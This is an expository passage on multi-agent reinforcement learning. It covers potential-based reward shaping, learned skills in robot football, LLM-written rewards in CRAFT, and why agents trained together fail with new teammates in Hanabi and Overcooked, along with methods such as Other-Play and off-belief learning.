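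The bonus that Al Omari and colleagues gave their thirsty agents comes close to this form. The penalty for losing water was as large as the reward for gaining it, so an agent could gain almost no reward by getting thirsty on purpose to drink again.

A potential still helps, because it changes what an agent tries first. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended a single-agent result to several agents learning at the same time. They proved that an agent with this extra reward behaves just like an agent that doesn't receive it but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values. Sekaran and Sen had already shown, with block-pushing agents, how much such starting values matter.

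### The same equilibria, but a different result

In a team, the equivalent of a best policy is a Nash equilibrium, the kind of stable joint policy that Claus and Boutilier's learners reached. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based rewards leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, no matter how many agents receive them. With the other agents' policies fixed, the extra reward shifts an agent's return by −Φ(s₀) whatever it does, so the agent can't gain from a change of behaviour that didn't increase its return before. According to *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014), extra rewards of any other form don't guarantee this.

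Designers may want to change the equilibria when agents have separate interests. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. If each player receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that changing the rewards in this way creates a different game with a different solution.

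A team with a shared reward usually has several equilibria, and here the designer's knowledge can do real damage. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which earns 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents each pick one of two actions. They earn 10 if the actions match and lose 10 if they don't. The researchers ran each version 100 times, for 100,000 episodes:

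- Without extra reward, the agents ended up matching their actions 72% of the time.
- With potentials that rose towards the matching outcome, they did so 100% of the time.
- With potentials that rose towards the mismatch, they never did. They settled on the safe route instead, and got there in about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for agents without extra reward.
- With plain bonuses, including 30 for reaching the mismatch, they learned to mismatch.

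Wrong knowledge lowered the team's score by one point per game when it was built into a potential, because it could at worst steer the agents to a poorer equilibrium. Adding wrong knowledge as a plain bonus lowered the score by 20 points, because the bonus made a losing outcome worth repeating.

Designers can express fairly rich advice as potentials. In KeepAway, a football exercise in which one side tries to keep the ball, *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* used potentials to encourage players to stay a minimum distance from teammates or take on specific roles. *MARS-RA* (2026) derives potentials from scores of each robot's contribution, which helps with credit assignment.

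*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary bonuses, but its learning was much less sensitive to the size of the rewards. This is useful when the designer knows what to encourage but not how strongly.

### When the advice conflicts

Advice that is sound for each agent can still be wrong for the team. In *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) studied two agents that had to collect six flags from a building with seven rooms and then reach a goal. Each agent could perceive only its own location and the flags it had picked up. When both had reached the goal, each received a reward of 100 for every flag the team had collected. Discounting made this reward worth less the longer the agents took.

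A planning program wrote a plan for each agent, and the potential rose with every completed step of the plan. In one version, the program planned for both agents together and divided the flags between them. These agents consistently learned to collect all six flags by short routes. In another version, it planned for each agent as if it were alone, so both plans included every flag. Typically, one agent abandoned its plan and walked straight to the goal while its teammate collected all six flags, which took longer. Over 30 runs, this team still did significantly better than a team with no advice.

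In the matching game, by contrast, bad advice was worse than none. The results probably differ because the plans were only partly wrong. Each plan correctly described where the flags were and how to reach them, and was wrong only about who should collect them. The matching game's bad potentials steered agents toward the worst outcome.

Devlin and Kudenko tried several fixes. When the agents competed for rewards, both followed their plans to the first two or three flags but then headed for the goal, so the team no longer collected all the flags. Starting every Q-value at 600, the highest possible reward, made the agents explore more, and some pairs then learned to divide the flags well. But the improvement for agents with conflicting plans just missed statistical significance, and with 12 flags training took so long that repeating the run was impractical. Plans that overlapped on fewer flags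 also helped, but somebody had to coordinate the plans. With 12 flags and a third agent that started in the middle of the building, the agents usually found a suitable division by themselves, because fewer flags were equally close to two of them.

### Learned skills inside a hand-written system

Designers can also decide which skills the agents should learn and in what order. Stone and Veloso used a version of this in simulated robot football and called it layered learning. A player first learned to intercept a moving ball. Players with this skill then practised passing, and the program learned to judge which passes were likely to succeed. In the top layer, the team learned where to pass, using those judgements as part of its input. Each layer made the next one easier, since players that could already intercept the ball didn't have to learn that and passing at the same time. But the designer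 has to choose useful layers, and a fault in a lower skill affects every layer above it.

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts layered learning among the successful methods in RoboCup's 3D simulation league. It adds that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in RoboCup train particular components, often inside a system with hand-designed parts or a hand-designed strategy.

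Labiosa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack*, built such a system for a league in which small humanoid robots play without outside control. They took the software for vision, localisation, walking and kicking from B-Human, the team that had won the league's top division in 2023. They also wrote the goalkeeper by hand. For the other players, they trained four policies with PPO and wrote a rule that chooses among them:

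| Learned policy | What it controls | When the written rule selects it |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning | Moving towards a position that a person chose | An upright teammate is closer to the ball |
| Near-goal | Small movements that push the ball into the goal | The robot is near the ball in the opponents' goal box |
| Ball duel | Walking speed and direction while dribbling | An opponent is within half a metre of the ball |
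| Mid-field | The angle of the next kick | In all other cases |

The team won the 2024 Challenge Shield, a five-a-side division, winning seven of its eight games, scoring 39 goals and conceding 7. Other teams had also built on B-Human's code, so better walking or vision is unlikely to explain the whole result. But the Challenge Shield is generally less competitive than the top division, and a tournament can't show how much the learned policies contributed.

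The researchers therefore tested the parts separately, with one attacking robot against a goalkeeper and a defender that were not allowed to kick. With all its ball-handling policies, the robot scored in 6 of 10 attempts. It never scored without the mid-field policy, scored 3 times without the ball-duel policy, and scored 4 times without the near-goal policy. Ten attempts are too few to be confident about the last two differences.

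A realistic simulator was too slow for practice on the whole field, so Labiosa and colleagues wrote a deliberately inaccurate one in which robots are sliding rectangles. It was good enough for learning where to go but misleading near the goal. On real robots, against a goalkeeper and a defender, a near-goal policy trained in the simple simulator scored in 4 of 10 attempts, while one trained in the realistic simulator scored in 9. In simulated tests, the two did about equally well (62 and 60 goals in 100 attempts), and against a goalkeeper alone the policy from the simple simulator looked better, with 77 goals to 62. Without tests on real robots, the researchers might have chosen the wrong policy.

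The written rule made some mistakes easy to correct. When the near-goal policy did better than expected at the tournament, the team enlarged the area where the rule selected it, without retraining. The team beat the same opponent 2–1 in its first game and, after several such changes, 8–0 in its last.

However, little of this team's cooperation was learned. Two of the policies were trained with a single robot on the field, and the written rule determines which robot goes for the ball. Each robot applies the rule independently, without considering which policies its teammates have selected, so roles can change rapidly. Labiosa and colleagues suggest adding communication and bidding, which would bring back the main idea of the contract net.

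### Separate skills and a written team objective

Recordings of teamwork are harder to collect than recordings of one robot at work. *Coordinated Diffusion* (Peters, Ferranti and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets each robot learn its skills alone and uses a written cost function to coordinate them. In its example, two robot arms on opposite sides of a table 1.8 metres wide have to move a cube from the left to a target on the right. Neither arm can reach all the way across, so one must put the cube down where the other can pick it up.

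Each arm learns a diffusion policy, a neural network that turns random noise, in small steps, into a sequence of movements like those in its training examples. A hand-written controller produced the examples in a simulator. In half of them an arm picked up and placed a cube, and in the other half it moved out of the way.

The designer then writes a cost J(s, a) for the joint action a of both arms in state s. It is high when the cube ends up far from the target, when the arms come too close to each other, and when the nearer arm stays away from the cube. The method draws joint actions with the probability

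$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{-J(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)\prod_i p_i(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where pᵢ is the policy that arm i learned alone, sᵢ is what that policy takes as input, and λ sets how weakly the cost counts. A similar formula can keep a learned agent close to recorded human play.

Suppose each arm, acting independently, reaches for the cube half the time and otherwise stays back. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 25%. Let the cost J be 0 if exactly one arm reaches, 2 if neither does and 3 if both do, and let λ be 1. The weights exp(−J/λ) are then 1, 0.14 and 0.05. After the probabilities are multiplied by these weights and rescaled, exactly one arm reaches 92% of the time, neither does 6%, and both do 2%.

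In practice there are too many movements to list. While the networks turn noise into movements, the program proposes many joint movements, simulates where each would leave the cube, and shifts the result towards those that best meet the designer's objective. This needs no further training, so the designer can change the objective and reuse the same skills for another task.

Peters and colleagues compared this with methods that learned from examples of both arms working together. With 1,000 examples each, their method finished faster and put the cube closer to the target than all four competitors. They then reduced the number of examples for their own method and one of the strongest competitors, and tested each in 50 simulated trials:

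| Training examples | Success with 1,000 | Success with 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Both arms together | 92% | 54% |
| One arm at a time, plus the written cost | not given | 88% |

The difference between 92% and 88% is only two trials. The method also worked in a demonstration on two real arms, but Peters and colleagues report no success rate for it.

Wrong knowledge can break the method, for example when the cost function leaves something out. When the cost function included only the distance to the target, performance fell substantially, but a version trained on examples of both arms did as well as before because the examples already contained the coordination. Steering each arm separately, without the collision term, sometimes sent both arms to the cube at once, causing delays, collisions and failures.

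The examples can also leave out a skill the team needs, and a better cost function can't fix that. If no example had shown an arm staying back, that action would have a probability of 0, and 0 times any weight is still 0. The designer therefore has to foresee every skill the team will need, but not how the skills fit together.

The method also needs a simulator that runs while the arms work and a single program that controls both arms. These requirements are reasonable for two arms on one table, but they rule out robots that lose contact with each other. They also rule out a partner with its own controller, since the program has to choose that partner's movements too.

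### Letting language models write the rewards

Writing a good reward or cost takes skill, and even experts get it wrong. Choi, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *CRAFT*, handed this job to language models, which coach the robots during training but don't act as teammates. The process has four steps:

1. A language model divides the task into at most five subtasks. For two arms lifting a pot, these might be approaching the handles, grasping them and lifting together.
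2. The model writes a reward for the current subtask as program code, and MAPPO trains the robots with it.
3. A second model, which can also interpret images, looks at snapshots and measurements from a test run and decides whether the robots have succeeded.
4. If they have failed, this model studies how each part of the reward changed during training and suggests a correction. The language model rewrites the reward and training starts again, up to three times. The robots then take what they have learned into the next subtask.

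In one case, the arms kept the pot level but didn't lift it the required 5 cm. According to the second model's output, the reward for lifting was too weak compared with the reward for balance. The revised code raised the weight for lifting from 80 to 200 and halved the weight for balance, and the next policy succeeded.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: two four-legged robots passing through a narrow gate, the same robots using a seesaw so that one could climb onto a platform, and the two arms lifting the pot. They compared it with Eureka, in which a language model writes and revises a reward for the whole task, and CurricuLLM, which uses subtasks but doesn't revise the rewards. The table gives average success rates.

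| Source of the reward | Gate | Seesaw | Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of the simulated task | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Eureka | 83% | 15% | 41% |
| CurricuLLM | 28% | 22% | 25% |
| CRAFT, final reward only, no subtasks | 15% | 25% | 8% |
| CRAFT | 78% | 59% | 95% |

These figures overstate every method's performance because they cover only the best three of five attempts. On the seesaw, two of CRAFT's five attempts never succeeded, and the average leaves both out. However, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well write better rewards.

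The expert knowledge in the developers' own rewards didn't help. These rewards gave credit for progress at every stage, yet the robots got stuck in half-finished behaviour, such as grasping the pot without lifting it or sending only one robot through the gate. Eureka's policies often lifted the pot, but with the arms twisted around the handles in ways that would be hard to reproduce on real robots.

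The model that judges success can also be wrong. It judged 30 of 35 test runs of the final tasks correctly. It rejected 5 of the 12 successful runs and accepted none of the failures. Rejecting a successful policy means extra training, but the robots would lack a skill they need for the next subtask if the model accepted a failed one.

Two real robots using the policy for the gate succeeded in 13 of 20 runs without further training. One of them had trouble moving forward slowly, so people had to adjust its speed commands.

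People also gave the language models a description of each task, an example reward and ready-made functions for measurements such as the tilt of the pot. The example reward alone gave success rates below 10%, so the models clearly contributed. But both the reward and the judgement of success depend on measurements that people chose. Choi and colleagues found that the judging model gave more weight to these numbers than to the images, so it could miss a failure that a person watching the robots would see.

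## Why do agents that learned together fail with new teammates?

CRAFT trained and tested the same two four-legged robots together. If somebody replaced one with a robot from a separate training run, the new pair might get stuck, even with the same gate and reward. This weakness is easy to miss because agents often do almost perfectly with their training partners. In Hanabi, SAD agents average 24.0 points out of 25 with the partners they trained with. When Hu and colleagues paired them with agents from other runs of the same algorithm, the average fell to 2.5.

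### How a new teammate changes the game

The joint history τ of a game is the record of all its states, observations and actions. With two agents, a history has the probability

$$P(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_1(a^1_t\mid h^1_t)\;\pi_2(a^2_t\mid h^2_t)\;P(s_{t+1},o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, hⁱ_t is what agent i has observed and done up to step t, and the last factor describes how the environment responds. Training adjusts π₁ to earn a high return over the histories that are likely with π₂. When a new teammate with the policy ρ₂ joins instead, ρ₂ replaces π₂ in the formula and other histories become likely. This change in the distribution of joint histories is teammate shift. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) attributes failures with new partners to this mismatch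 between training and test histories.

The reality gap in the robot swarms comes from a change in the last factor, the environment. Under teammate shift the environment stays the same, so even a perfect simulator doesn't prevent it.

A new teammate may lead the agent into situations it never practised, where neural networks often behave unpredictably. The teammate may also do something familiar for an unfamiliar reason, such as giving a "red" hint to mean "discard" instead of "play". With more varied practice, the agent can learn to handle unfamiliar situations, but it still won't know what a particular new teammate means by "red".

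### The lever game

In the lever game of Hu and colleagues, where a match pays 1 on nine levers and 0.9 on the tenth, unfamiliar situations can't arise, because both players move only once and at the same time. Two players that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1. Chance decides which one, for example through the random starting values of their policies. If each training run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, two players from separate runs earn on average

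$$\sum_{i=1}^{9}\frac19\cdot\frac19\cdot 1=\frac19\approx 0.11$$

Agents trained together in self-play never choose the 0.9 lever, because they can agree on a lever during training and would lose 0.1 by choosing that one. Strangers would score about eight times as much by choosing it as by each choosing the lever they learned in self-play. Longer training wouldn't help, because the agents have already found a best joint policy for the problem they were given. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, none would stand out, and strangers could average no more than 0.1.

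Numbers on the levers would make the game easier, since two strangers might both choose lever 1. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) rules this out by giving each player its own random numbering, which stays fixed over several rounds. Once the players match by luck, though, they can both keep pulling the same lever in later rounds.

Other-Play, a training method that Hu and colleagues designed to avoid arbitrary choices, can still produce agents that fail with new teammates. Treutlein and colleagues analyse a game with two levers and two rounds, in which a mismatch scores −1. Suppose a match scores 1. Both players choose at random in the first round, so they match half the time. After a match, "repeat your lever" and "switch to the other lever" work equally well if both players follow the same rule. Two repeaters or two switchers average 0.5 over the game, but a repeater and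 a switcher average −0.5 because they always choose different levers after a match. Repeating may seem more natural to people, but the payoffs don't favour it, and both rules are optimal under Other-Play.

### How small departures add up

In longer games, a partner can differ only slightly from the one an agent trained with and still change the game. Suppose that at each move, whatever has happened before, the new partner departs from the expected action with a probability of at most ε. The partner then makes all of its T moves as expected with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^T, so the chance that the game leaves familiar histories is at most

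$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

For ε = 0.05 and T = 30, this probability is 0.79, so a partner that acts as expected 95% of the time can take the agent into unfamiliar histories in about four games out of five. With ε = 0.01, the probability is 0.26 over 30 moves and 0.98 over the 400 steps of an Overcooked game.

The same number limits how far the average score can fall. Games without a departure go just as they would have with the original partner, so only games with a departure can lower the average. In a game scored from 0 to 25, the average can fall by at most 25 × 0.79, or nearly 20 points.

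This bound assumes the worst case, in which the agent drops from a perfect score to nothing after a single unexpected action. An agent that has practised recovering may lose very little. The bound is also of little use when conventions clash, because the partner may depart from the expected action at nearly every opportunity, which would put ε close to 1. In the lever game, a single departure loses everything.

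### Clashing conventions

Such clashes occur in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues trained 12 SAD agents, with four network designs and three random seeds per design. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to signal that its partner should discard the first card, but another agent interpreted the same hint as a signal to play the second card. Nothing in the two training runs had pushed the agents to give the hint the same meaning.

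Agents from separate runs don't always cooperate this badly. For a test with people, Hu and colleagues picked an already published self-play agent that did well in cross-play, averaging 21.0 with agents that differed from it only in random seed. Differences in network design probably made the 12 SAD agents less compatible, although a designer can hardly count on new teammates to use the same network.

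A small game by Ni and colleagues makes it easy to calculate how many points agents lose when their codes differ. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, A to D. Bob sees the signal and guesses the number, earning 1 if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong. Either player can also bail out of a round for 0. One trained pair might use A, B, C and D for 1, 2, 3 and 4, while another swaps the meanings of B and C. Each pair earns 16 points with its own code. If Alice comes from one pair and Bob from the other, Bob is right about half the time and they earn about 0, no more than if they had bailed out every time. If Bob's code were drawn at random from all 24 possible ones, he would be right a quarter of the time on average, and they would average −8.

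Bob could work out a stranger's code during play, since the game reveals the true number after every round. But training with only one code doesn't reward an agent for learning to do this. Unfamiliar inputs can't explain the loss, because Bob saw all four signals in training.

### Unfamiliar states

In other games, an agent with enough practice could understand any competent partner's behaviour. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Button Game to show this. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button can light an even-numbered or an odd-numbered bulb, depending on the pet. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the pet. Whichever button Alice presses, Bob can tell the pet from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so the players don't need a convention.

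Ten pairs of Alice and Bob agents trained by self-play still failed when they swapped partners. Each Bob had practised only with the bulbs its own Alice tended to light, and had not learned the general rule. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all ten Alices.

Gessler and colleagues suspected that much of the trouble in Overcooked was of this kind. Learned chefs could get stuck even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. When the other player left plates on several counters, some chefs stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, though they were able to do everything needed to make the next soup.

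To test the idea, the researchers trained ten agents with PPO in ordinary self-play and ten in self-play with more varied starting positions. For the second group, they repeatedly let all the agents play one another, saved every tenth state and started further self-play from the saved states. These agents therefore practised in situations that arise when strangers play together, but never trained with a stranger. Both groups had the same number of training steps. The table gives average scores.

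| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens already had almost no gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Varied starts nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination and closed more than half of it in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of the possible states caused most of the failures, and that the original Overcooked is therefore not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination. An agent can improve its cross-play score there by becoming more robust, without getting better at working out what a partner intends.

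The conclusion is less convincing for Coordination Ring, where cross-play scores doubled but a gap of 71 points remained. A chef can't learn from practice in unusual positions which way round the loop a stranger will go. The saved states may also have made the ten runs more alike, since all the agents started from the same collection. Still, the experiment shows that a low cross-play score alone is not evidence that conventions clash.

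Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens where varied practice should not be enough. In OvercookedV2, chefs see only the area around them, there are several ingredients, and the game picks a recipe at random. In some kitchens, only one chef can see the recipe and has to tell the other. Agents that trained together invented signals, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter. A partner from another training run would stand still or keep delivering the wrong soup.

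In one of these kitchens, ordinary agents averaged 154 in self-play and −55 in cross-play, and varied starts raised the cross-play score only to −17. In a kitchen where agents found out whether the soup was right when they delivered it, but had no reliable way to communicate the recipe beforehand, the cross-play score rose from −81 to −55. Varied starts helped much more in a simple kitchen where the informed chef could show the recipe by starting to cook it. The cross-play score there rose from 36 to 112, compared with about 170 in self-play. When a chef puts an onion in the pot, the partner can infer something about the recipe, whatever conventions the two have learned.

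### Relying on a careful partner

An agent can also come to depend on its partner's skill. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2020) trained seven agents with Rainbow, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Each learner practised with one hand-designed, rule-based agent. The paper then tested every learner with all seven rule-based agents and with a copy of itself.

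One of the partners, IGGI, plays a card only if the available information guarantees that the card fits. The learner trained with IGGI averaged 11.0 points with it, but only 2.1 with Outer, another careful rule-based agent, and 0.4 with a copy of itself. Canaan and colleagues suggest that IGGI's caution hid the learner's mistakes. If the learner hinted at a card that couldn't be played, IGGI waited for more information and the team lost nothing. The learner may therefore have learned to treat each hint it received as a signal to play, without learning to avoid giving misleading hints. If so, two copies playing together would soon lose all three lives.

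Outer is just as cautious, and the learner trained with it also scored 0.4 with a copy of itself. By contrast, Piers plays a card if the chance that it fits is above 60%, and the learner trained with it scored 4.2 with a copy of itself and 14.4 with IGGI. These scores support the explanation, although the researchers did not examine individual games to confirm it. Short training may also have contributed, since most learners had not yet matched the scores their rule-based partners achieved with copies of themselves.

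Another learner trained with all seven partners in turn. It averaged 10.4 points with them, about the same as the rule-based agents averaged with their own copies. But it scored only 5.6 with a copy of itself, because it had never played with another learner. Training with several partners therefore doesn't guarantee success with a different kind of partner. *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) reports that most learners played well only with partners from training, but that training with one particular rule-based agent led to a much more general policy.

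A partner can also stop contributing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) describes tests for Overcooked in which the other chef stands still or moves at random. To pass, an agent has to notice this and take over the other chef's work. Other tests start with a finished soup on a counter, the wrong object in the agent's hands or the agent blocking its partner's path. No learned agent passed more than 65% of the tests. Training in more varied states improved the test results but lowered the average reward in ordinary games, so a developer who looked only at the average might have rejected the more robust agent.

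### Making a weaker partner worse

Canaan and colleagues' results show that a skilled newcomer can harm even a weak team. They trained five more Rainbow agents by self-play and paired them with the seven rule-based agents. Two of the rule-based agents play so recklessly that they lose nearly every game with any partner, so the table shows the average scores of only the other five rule-based agents.

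| Rule-based agent | With a copy of itself | With Piers | With the five self-play learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 10.2 | 13.7 | 2.4 to 3.8 |
| Outer | 13.8 | 15.7 | 4.3 to 7.1 |
| IGGI | 15.9 | 16.9 | 3.6 to 4.8 |
| Van den Bergh | 16.1 | 17.2 | 6.0 to 8.9 |
| Piers | 16.9 | 16.9 | 7.7 to 8.8 |

Internal is the weakest of the five because it doesn't track what its partner already knows and so repeats hints. Piers makes up for some of this and raises the team's score by 3.5 points. The learners score higher than Piers in self-play, between 17.8 and 19.2, but Internal does far worse with them than with another weak player like itself.

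The scores are low partly because a team got 0 if it lost all three lives. A learner that takes a repeated hint as a signal to play could lose those lives quickly. But IGGI's results are nearly as poor, so the problem isn't only the partner's weakness. Canaan and colleagues leave open whether the learners more often misled their partners or misread their partners' hints. The rule-based agents that do best with the learners are the two that take risks, which may suit the learners' preference for hinting at playable cards.

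These five learners had evidently learned conventions that worked only among themselves. Any two of them scored between 18.3 and 19.3 together, about as much as each did with its own copy, which had made them seem good candidates for teamwork with strangers. A good cross-play score within one algorithm is therefore weak evidence that an agent will work well with partners from any other source.

### A different team size or a different view

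A policy can stop working when the number of teammates changes, even if every teammate is familiar. Canaan and colleagues' networks for two-player Hanabi have 20 outputs, one for each possible action: playing or discarding any of five cards, and hinting at any of five colours or five ranks. A third player adds ten possible hints, which these networks have no outputs for, and a five-player game has 48 actions.

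Agents can also fail because of how their inputs are encoded. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* that an extra hand of cards rearranges the string of zeros and ones that describes the game, so what a network has learned about one position in the string no longer applies. They replaced the string with a written description, which gets longer when a player joins, and their agent was the first to play Hanabi with any number of players from two to five. Zhang and colleagues' four-legged robots avoid the problem because their depth camera gives an image of the same size however many robots are nearby.

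The best way to play also depends on team size. The hat code, for example, is only worth using with several players. A two-player policy may therefore be a poor choice in a larger game, even if it is legal there.

Limited visibility makes strangers harder to work with because an agent may not see what they are doing. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, tested learned agents that could see their partners only within a small area. The researchers trained their own agent to estimate where a hidden partner was and what it would do next. With 12 unfamiliar partners, it averaged 249 points in an open layout, compared with 166 for the best of six other methods. In a ring-shaped layout, it scored 126 against 77. In a third layout, it scored 25 against 24, a difference well within the margin of error. All the methods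 had the same restricted view, so the results show that keeping track of a hidden partner can help, but not how much the restriction itself lowered scores. Some of the improvement came from a better way of generating practice partners.

Teammates can also fail because they see the same thing differently. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) uses a three-lever version of the lever game in which payoffs vary from round to round. Each player sees the payoffs with random errors, and they lose 2 if they pull different levers. Suppose the true payoffs of two levers are 6 and 5.5. One player might see 6.2 and 5.4, while the other sees 5.6 and 5.9. If both follow the sensible rule of pulling the lever that looks best, they pull different ones. They fail even though they share a policy, because the rule doesn't account for what the other player might see.

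### Do hand-designed agents fail too?

Published scores for two-player Hanabi show that hand-designed agents can also lose points with new partners. The scores below come from separate studies that used different deals and partners, so small differences between them mean little.

| Agent | Type | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional AI | Rule-based | 12.6 | 13.8 |
| Van den Bergh | Rule-based | 13.8 | 10.8 |
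| Piers | Rule-based | 17.3 | 11.2 |
| RIS-MCTS | Rule-based, with search | 20.6 | 13.3 |
| ACHA | Learned | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| SAD | Learned | 24.0 | 3.0 |
| SAD with card prediction | Learned | 24.0 | 21.1 |
| Other-Play | Learned | 24.1 | 22.5 |

The rule-based agents score lower than ACHA and SAD in self-play but lose less in cross-play. However, the two types faced different kinds of cross-play partners. The learned agents played with agents from other runs of their own algorithm, while the rule-based agents played with programs that worked in other ways. ACHA and SAD therefore lost nearly all their points with partners that should have been fairly similar to them. This difference also makes the last two rows look better, since Other-Play scored 22.5 with similar partners and might do worse with Piers.

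The last three cross-play scores also leave out the worst of 12 trained agents. With that agent included, Hu and colleagues report scores of 2.5 for SAD, 17.7 for SAD with card prediction and 22.1 for Other-Play. Card prediction is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether its own cards are playable. Hu and colleagues think it helps because it encourages agents to act on what hints actually reveal.

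Much of the drop for Piers may come from the choice of partners. In Canaan and colleagues' tests, Piers averaged 11.5 over all seven rule-based agents, close to the figure in the table. That average includes two reckless agents, which would not count as competent under the usual definition of ad hoc teamwork. With the four other competent agents, Piers averaged almost 16. The five competent agents, all hand-designed, did no worse on average with each other than with their own copies. They averaged 14.8 points over the ten possible pairings of different agents and 14.6 with copies.

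These agents were partly related, however. Internal and Outer have the same designer, the Van den Bergh agent started as a variation on that designer's strategy, and IGGI and Piers both come from another group. All five mostly act on the literal content of hints, so they interpret a hint that a card is red the same way, even if they then choose different actions.

Hand-designed agents with a more elaborate code have no such protection. Piers would take each hint literally, so a player using the hat code would be useless to it. SmartBot scores about 23 with a copy of itself, but when Bard and colleagues paired it with ACHA, the team scored almost nothing. A written policy with high self-play scores can therefore fail as completely as a learned one, though this result doesn't show which of the two agents contributed more to the failure.

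Rules have a clearer advantage in unfamiliar states. Knott and colleagues also gave their Overcooked tests to a hand-designed planner, which chooses a sensible next step based on the current state of the kitchen. It passed 86% of the tests with unusual states and 95% of those with unusual partners. It also passed 75% of the tests meant to require memory, such as noticing that the other chef has stopped moving. The planner has almost no memory, yet it did better on these tests than the learned agents, which had memory.

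Knott and colleagues used the planner to check that their tests were reasonable and expected it to score lower than learned agents in ordinary games, so it wasn't a neutral competitor. But its results are consistent with what the Button Game showed. The planner calculates each step from the current positions of the chefs and objects, so it doesn't matter whether anyone has left plates on those counters before.

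## How can agents be trained and tested for teammates they have never met?

A learned agent, unlike Knott and colleagues' planner, depends on its training, so researchers have tried to change that training. Some remove arbitrary conventions from it, some vary the training partners, some vary the environment, and others train agents to work out during play what kind of partner they have. None of these methods requires the actual partner in advance, but each relies on an assumption about what that partner will be like.

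### Removing arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues built Other-Play around the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a way of relabelling states, actions and observations that changes neither the rules nor the rewards. In Hanabi, nothing changes if we swap red and blue throughout, and there are 120 ways to rearrange the five colours. Where self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), Other-Play maximises the average return over a set Φ of symmetries:

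$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

Here φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its labels changed. The program draws a random relabelling for each player before every training game. When one player gives a "red" hint, the other may see a "yellow" hint about cards that also look yellow. The hint still tells the other player which cards share a colour. But the two can't agree that "red" means "play your newest card" and "yellow" means "discard your oldest", because the other player would usually see a different colour from the one given.

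Other-Play raised the average cross-play score of SAD agents in Hanabi from 2.5 to 15.3. Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other training runs, while those with more complicated networks did less well. One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours can't break this convention because the convention treats all colours alike.

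The designer has to supply the list of symmetries. Hu and colleagues also assume that the partner's designer has prepared for strangers. They proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. Two agents trained with Other-Play will both pull the 0.9 lever in the lever game, but a partner trained with ordinary self-play will not.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, also dealt with conventions that have nothing to do with symmetry. Their method limits what an agent can read into its partner's actions. Training starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually random play. The agent learns a new policy π₁ as if all past actions had come from π₀ and all future actions will come from π₁. The value of a situation is then

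$$V^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(h_i)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim B_{\pi_0}(h_i)}\big[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\big]$$

where hᵢ is what player i has observed and done, and B gives the probability of each full history τ, hidden cards included, if everybody had played π₀ so far. A hint from a random player has only its literal meaning. A card that it points out as green is green, but is no more likely to be playable.

A small game shows the effect. Alice sees a pet, either a cat or a dog, that a barrier hides from Bob. She can signal to him with a light, give up 5 points to remove the barrier, or end the game for 1 point. Bob then either guesses the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or ends the game for 0.5. Agents trained together by self-play agree on a code for the light and score 10. When they are paired with strangers, Bob guesses right only about half the time, so the average score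 is about 0.

Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random. Guessing would earn him 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5 instead. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier. Agents from all ten training runs removed the barrier and earned 5 when paired with one another.

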